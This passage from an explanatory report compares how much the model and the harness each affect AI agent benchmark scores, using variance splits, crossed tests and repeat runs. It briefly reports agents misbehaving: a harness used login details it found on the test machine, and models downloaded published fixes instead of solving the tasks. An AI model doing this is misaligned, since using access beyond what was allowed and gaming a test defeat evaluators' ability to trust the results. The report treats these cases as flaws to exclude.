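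To reveal such a defect, the firm could run a weaker model with the old and new descriptions. If the new description helps that model too, the tool needed repair, however well the stronger model performs with the old one. HarnessFix reports a similar test, in which a GAIA harness repaired using GPT-5 mini's failures also raised the scores of four other models by 5.5 to 9.5 points. Repairs based on each model's own failures raised those scores by 14.5 to 17.7 points. Some of the defects therefore affected every model, while other repairs seem to have suited a particular one.

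A patch made for one model can harm another. Jin and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol written guidance that an automatic method had optimized for Qwen3.5-9B, and its score on one set of questions fell from 62.0% to 13.6%. The right answer still appeared in 74.1% of its responses, but the guidance led it to fill the answer field with a worksheet. In *Co-Harness*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) expect that a stronger model can also run into new faults, because it gets further into tasks that a weaker one would have failed early. After changing models, a team should test the new model with and without each old patch, and remove any patch that no longer improves the results.

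## Measuring how much the model and the harness each contribute

Rerunning a failed task with one part changed explains only that failure. To decide whether to spend money on a better model or a better harness, a team needs to know how much success rates vary with each across many tasks. Leaderboards seldom provide this information. If one company's model scores 70% in its own harness and a rival's model scores 60% in a different harness, the ten-point gap could come from either the model or the harness.

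### Splitting the variation in scores

A crossed comparison runs every model in every harness on the same tasks. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) did this in *MedicalHarness* with five open models, five harnesses and 107 medical tasks, such as finding a drug dose in a long patient history or resolving an insurance denial across several websites. Each model attempted each task three times in each harness, for a total of 8,025 attempts, all with the same time limit.

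Let y(m, h, r) be the average score of model m in harness h on run r. The method splits this score into an overall average and four departures from it:

y(m, h, r) = μ + α(m) + β(h) + γ(m, h) + ε(m, h, r)

Here μ is the average of all the scores. The model effect α(m) is model m's average minus μ, and the harness effect β(h) is harness h's average minus μ. The interaction γ(m, h) is what remains of the average for the pair of model m and harness h after subtracting μ and both effects. It is positive if the two do better together than you would expect from their separate averages. The repeat-run noise ε(m, h, r) is run r's score minus the pair's average.

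Squaring each part and adding up the squares over every model, harness and run gives

Σ(y − μ)² = Σα² + Σβ² + Σγ² + Σε²

The equation is exact because every model ran equally often in every harness, which makes the cross terms cancel. Dividing each term on the right by the total gives that term's share of the variation.

| Kind of medical task | Model | Harness | Interaction | Repeat runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
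| Choosing and using clinical calculators | 73.2% | 5.3% | 9.5% | 12.0% |
| Finding facts in long patient histories | 47.4% | 25.4% | 14.4% | 12.8% |
| Processing clinical data | 36.4% | 9.6% | 14.1% | 39.8% |
| Working in a browser | 73.2% | 9.5% | 9.4% | 8.0% |
| Average | 57.5% | 12.4% | 11.9% | 18.2% |

The model accounts for most of the variation on average, but the harness matters much more when the agent has to search a long history. Noise is largest in clinical data processing, where even the best model-harness pair succeeded only about 10% of the time, so a few lucky attempts could change the agents' ranking.

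### A two-by-two example

In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang and colleagues tested agents on the 45 problems in SWE-bench Verified that should take an experienced programmer at least an hour, a set they call SWE-bench-45. Each agent attempted every problem four times. To keep the arithmetic simple, the table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded for two models and two harnesses.

| | Codex CLI | OpenCode | Model's average |
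|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 36.11 | 32.22 | 34.17 |
| MiniMax M3 | 30.56 | 62.78 | 46.67 |
| Harness's average | 33.34 | 47.50 | 40.42 |

MiniMax's average is 6.25 points above the overall average of 40.42, and DeepSeek's is 6.25 below it. OpenCode's average is 7.08 points above the overall average, and Codex's is 7.08 below it. If the two effects added up, MiniMax in OpenCode would score 40.42 + 6.25 + 7.08 = 53.75. It scored 62.78, so the interaction is 9.03 points. The interaction has the same size in every cell of a two-by-two table, but its sign varies. It is +9.03 for MiniMax in OpenCode and DeepSeek in Codex, and −9.03 for the other two pairs.

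Squaring the figures for the model (6.25), the harness (7.08) and their interaction (9.03) gives about 39, 50 and 82. The model therefore accounts for about 23% of the variation between the four cells, the harness for 29% and the interaction for 48%. The cell averages include repeat-run noise, but each one covers 180 attempts. If the attempts are independent, noise would typically shift the interaction by less than two points, so it can't explain an interaction of 9.03.

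The interaction between model and harness is so large that it makes little sense to compare models without naming the harness. DeepSeek beats MiniMax by almost 6 points in Codex but loses to it by more than 30 in OpenCode. GPT-5.5 solved 65.6% of the same problems in Codex, so a firm that tried MiniMax only in Codex would have thought GPT-5.5 more than twice as good. In OpenCode, MiniMax came within three points of GPT-5.5's Codex score.

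### The same models and harnesses on other tasks

Those four cells come from a larger grid in which Zhang and colleagues ran four open models in four harnesses, with four attempts per task. Two of the six benchmarks require images, which DeepSeek V4 Flash can't process, so they ran only the other three models on those. Including some extra reference systems and stress tests, the study covers 52,168 attempts. All the harnesses had the same tool permissions, budgets and stopping limits, but each kept its own instructions, context handling and error recovery.

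Applying the formula to the published averages on the other four benchmarks gives very different answers, although the models and harnesses are the same.

| Benchmark | Model | Harness | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench-45 (programming) | 34% | 34% | 32% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work) | 58% | 13% | 29% |
| VitaBench (customer service) | 86% | 3% | 11% |
| LOCA-bench (long material) | 9% | 67% | 23% |

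On VitaBench, the researchers turned off the harnesses' own file, command and browsing tools, so agents could act only through the simulated businesses' services. The harnesses could therefore differ in fewer ways, which probably explains part of their small contribution to the results. A firm whose agent works through a few fixed services may likewise gain little from changing harness.

The study also measures how often an attempt finishes properly, meaning that it ends normally and leaves a result the grader can read, whether or not the result is right. MiniMax in Codex scored only 36 out of 100 on AgentSkillOS, a benchmark in which the agent picks from a library of 200 skills and hands over finished files. It finished properly in just over a third of its attempts, but those averaged about 95. A firm that got such a result should work on how attempts end before it looks for a more capable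 model. By contrast, Kimi K2.7's ClawMark attempts in the same harness, described earlier, finished normally but scored poorly.

An attempt can also solve the problem but fail to finish properly. On SWE-bench-45, MiniMax solved 31.1% of problems in DeepAgents and 30.6% in Codex. If we count only solutions from attempts that finished properly, its score falls to 25.6% in DeepAgents and stays at 30.6% in Codex, which puts Codex ahead. The stricter count may be better for unattended work, because a fix is of little use if the run crashes before anyone receives it.

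Zhang and colleagues suggest looking in different places depending on how an attempt fails. If attempts end abnormally, the likely causes are timeouts, poor error recovery or a model that doesn't follow the harness's format. If they end normally but leave nothing to grade, the fault is more likely in how the agent stops and submits its work. If they finish properly but with the wrong result, an investigator should read the traces for bad plans and for actions that never happened.

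No harness was best for every model. On SWE-bench-45, MiniMax and Kimi did best in OpenCode, while DeepSeek and Qwen3.6-35B did best in Codex. To help people choose one harness for several models, the researchers compared each score with the same model's best score in any harness, counting only properly finished attempts. OpenCode reached 87% of the best, Pi 77%, Codex 74% and DeepAgents 64%. OpenCode stayed first when any one model or benchmark was left out, but the order of the others changed. A firm that uses only one model would do better to test that model in each harness.

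### Whether the model or the harness matters more

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks, the choice of harness often matters at least as much as the choice among models of similar strength. They say that a better model makes fewer mistakes, but the harness determines what happens after a mistake. This overstates the harness's role in recovery, because the models that Kaynar's team exposed to the same tool faults recovered at very different rates. Good evidence still supports the narrower claim about how much results vary with the harness.

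One test ran GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on 100 programming problems, twice in each of three harnesses. The simplest harness had no retries, context compression or checks, while the fullest had all three and could also return to an earlier state. Moving from the simplest to the fullest raised GLM-5.1's score by 13 points and the other two models' scores by 8.5 each. Switching models within a harness changed the score by at most 5 points. On average, the variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models.

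The design made a high ratio likely because the researchers picked three models that were close together on a leaderboard and built the harnesses to range from weak to strong. They don't claim that the ratio holds elsewhere. They report that the order of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons between harnesses, but three of those reversals depend on a gap of half a point, which is one attempt in 200.

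Other studies found that the choice of harness matters about as much as the choice of model. *How good is your harness?* reports that on Terminal-Bench 2.0, picking the best harness raised scores about as much as picking the best model. On the coding benchmark Claw-SWE-Bench, the choice of model changed the score by 29.4 points. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) reports that five harnesses running the same model on that benchmark differed by 27.4 points.

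The strongest evidence that the model contributes more than the harness comes from Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*. They ran eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks. After adjusting for the difficulty of each benchmark, the gap between the best and worst models was 45.1 points on a 100-point scale, 5.2 times the 8.7-point gap between the best and worst harnesses.

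This design favored finding a large model effect about as much as the previous one favored finding a large harness effect. The eight models ranged from the small GPT-5 nano to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, so a wide performance gap was almost certain. Each model also ran in only two harnesses, a shared one called Terminus-2 and one from the model's own company. No Claude model ran in Codex, for example, so the study can't show how well Codex would suit one.

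Shi and colleagues later tested newer models on Harbor-Index, a selection of 82 hard tasks, where the effects of changing the model and changing the harness seem closer in size. GPT-5.5 passed 19.5% of tasks in Terminus-2 and 28.0% in Codex. That 8.5-point gain is larger than GPT-5.5's 7.3-point lead over Claude Opus 4.8 when each ran in its own company's harness. However, the gain amounts to only seven tasks, with one attempt per task.

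In ShellBench, Koc and colleagues found larger score gaps between models than between harnesses, except among the top models. For the 18 models that ran in all five harnesses, the median gap between the best and worst model in a harness was 47.9 points, and the median gap between the best and worst harness for a model was 8.3 points. Among the five highest-scoring models, the corresponding median gaps were 7.9 points between models and 9.6 between harnesses.

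Splitting the variation in the published averages makes the contrast clearer. The shares include some repeat-run noise, which mainly inflates the interaction.

| Comparison | Model | Harness | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues: similar models, weak to strong harnesses | 3% | 88% | 9% |
| ShellBench: 18 models of very different strength | 94% | Under 1% | 5% |
| ShellBench: the five highest-scoring models | 19% | 40% | 41% |

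Most of the disagreement therefore comes from what each study compared. Even a small change in the list of models can reverse whether the model or the harness appears to matter more. In the medical study, the variance between harnesses on long patient histories was 0.64 times the variance between models with all five models included, but 1.45 times with only three.

Koc and colleagues warn against treating their top-five result as a rule about strong models. They picked the five by their scores on the test itself, and any five models chosen that way will have similar scores. This selection narrows the gap between models but has no comparable effect on the gap between harnesses. A firm can avoid this bias by choosing its shortlist before the test, for example by price or by results on another benchmark.

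Four of the five models (GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon) got their lowest scores in Claude Code, while the fifth, Claude Fable 5.2, got its second-best score there. Anthropic makes both Claude Code and Fable, and may have tuned each for the other. But Fable did better still in Hermes, an independent harness, so a company's own harness isn't always the best choice for its model. Several of ShellBench's developers maintain OpenClaw, another of the five harnesses, but it came third on average, so there is no obvious sign that they favored it.

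These results suggest that replacing a leading model with a much weaker one will usually lower an agent's scores by more than any change of harness can recover. When choosing between two leading models, the harness may matter as much as the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one of the two ARC-AGI-3 set-ups and 99.9% in the other, so the harness can have a large effect even with a very strong model.

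### Whether harness differences exceed repeat-run noise

Many harness comparisons run each model-harness pair only once, but repeated runs of one unchanged agent on SWE-bench Verified have differed by up to 6 points. A 4-point gap between two harnesses could therefore disappear if the comparison were repeated.

Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that gives the model only a command line. They repeated many of the runs with nothing changed and counted how many tasks passed in one run and failed in another. The tasks were the same 45 hard programming problems that Zhang and colleagues used.

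| Difference between the two runs | Tasks with a different result (median) |
|---|---|
| None | 13% |
| Harness | 13% |
| Model | 26% |

Changing the harness altered no more results than rerunning the same agent did. Four of the models also attempted 445 easier problems. Liu and Han compared the three harnesses in pairs for each of these four, and could rule out a gap of more than 5 points in eight of the twelve comparisons.

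A single run can mislead a firm into reporting a harness effect. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, all three harnesses were within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, which was statistically significant by the usual test, but the difference was not significant when both runs were combined.

Small tests are especially likely to miss real differences between harnesses. With one attempt at each of 45 tasks, a real 13-point difference would reach statistical significance only about half the time. With 445 tasks, a 5-point difference would do so about four times in five.

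A few pairings did show large effects. On the 445 problems, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. When a reply reached the length limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended this way, and 33 failed. Raising the limit on the affected tasks increased the passes from 86 to 99 out of 146, which suggests that cut-off replies were part of the problem but doesn't prove it. On the 45 hard problems, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent.

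Liu and Han didn't test MiniMax or Kimi, the models with the large gaps between harnesses in the other study, so their conclusion doesn't necessarily conflict with MiniMax's 32-point gap between Codex and OpenCode on the same 45 problems. In that study, DeepSeek V4 Flash's best and worst harnesses were only 5 points apart, and Qwen3.6-35B's were 12 apart. The two studies agree well where they overlap. Qwen3.6-35B in OpenCode solved 22% of the problems in one and 24% in the other. Together, they suggest that changing the harness makes little difference for many models and a very large one for a few. A firm has to test its model to find out which group it belongs to.

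Cost differs between harnesses more consistently than success does. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the hard problems, each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode, with no detectable difference in how many tasks the model solved. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three harnesses, OpenCode, Goose and OpenHands-SDK. Pass rates differed by 0 to 8 points, with most of the differences within the margin of error, but tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

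### Whether the harnesses were connected equally well

To run an agent on a benchmark, researchers need an adapter, software that gives the agent each task and collects its work for the grader. A poor adapter can make a harness look worse than it is. Liu and Han cite a harness in Claw-SWE-Bench that scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with the full one. That 54-point gap is about twice the gap between the benchmark's best and worst harnesses.

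Adapters can also break individual tasks. Shi and colleagues converted more than 80 benchmarks, including GAIA2, to a common format. On all four GAIA2 tasks they reviewed, the adapter never triggered the simulated events that the grader was waiting for, so every attempt timed out whatever the agent did. As one safeguard, they ran the same agent and model on the original and converted versions of a benchmark and compared the scores.

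The way a test collects answers can favor one harness over another. In the medical study, agents were supposed to save their answers in a file, but about 15% of the answers on two kinds of task appeared only in the closing message. Wang and colleagues accepted answers from either place; grading only the files would have changed the harnesses' ranking. They also traced each harness's network connections before the study and excluded a harness that had found login details on the test machine and used them to get answers from a different model.

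Internet access can distort a comparison too. In Liu and Han's early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix for the problem they were supposed to solve in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked the network. If only one harness had offered web access, it would have looked far better at programming than it was.

MiniMax's poor result in Codex on SWE-bench-45 could conceivably be a connection fault of this sort. The connection can't have been completely broken, because MiniMax in Codex had the best score on LOCA-bench. The study doesn't identify the cause, so it would be premature to blame Codex's design.

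### Why a share of the variation does not explain a particular failure

The harness's share of the variation in a set of scores describes differences between scores, and a fault that affects every agent equally creates no differences. If the harness accounts for 29% of the variation, it therefore did not necessarily cause 29% of the failures.

In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026) ran four models in five harnesses on 156 cases at a simulated bank. In some cases, the agent had to work out whether a customer was still within the 14-day limit for withdrawing from a loan. Agents got only 67% to 71% of these cases right in every harness. One harness used a second call to the same model to review each action. This helped with some other rules but not with this one, presumably because the reviewer also miscounted the days.

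The harness therefore accounts for almost none of the variation on this rule. Huyut concludes that no harness can fix a rule that the model can't compute. But ordinary code can count days, and none of the five harnesses used code to do so. A date calculator might have removed most of these failures, which would make them product or joint failures by the definitions used here. A crossed comparison can measure only the effects of differences among the harnesses it includes.

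Shares also average over many tasks. Suppose a firm tests two models and two harnesses on 200 invoices and finds that the model accounts for 80% of the variation. One supplier's invoice keeps failing, so the firm runs that invoice 20 times in each combination:

| | Current harness | Other harness |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | 2 of 20 correct | 18 of 20 correct |
| Other model | 1 of 20 correct | 19 of 20 correct |

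Changing the harness cures this failure and changing the model doesn't, so it is a product failure, whatever the overall shares are.

Replacing a whole harness changes the instructions, tools, context handling and stopping rules together, so it doesn't show which part was at fault. Wang and colleagues built a harness whose features they could switch off one at a time. On browser tasks, turning off the summaries of earlier steps cut Qwen3.6-35B's success rate from 44% to 5%, because the history outgrew the space allowed for it in 67 of 72 attempts. Turning off the planning tool made no difference to that model, but it cut GPT-OSS-120B's success rate from 18% to almost zero and made its attempts much shorter. The same feature can therefore be essential for one model and useless for another, so a firm that removes a feature to save money should rerun its tests with the model it uses.
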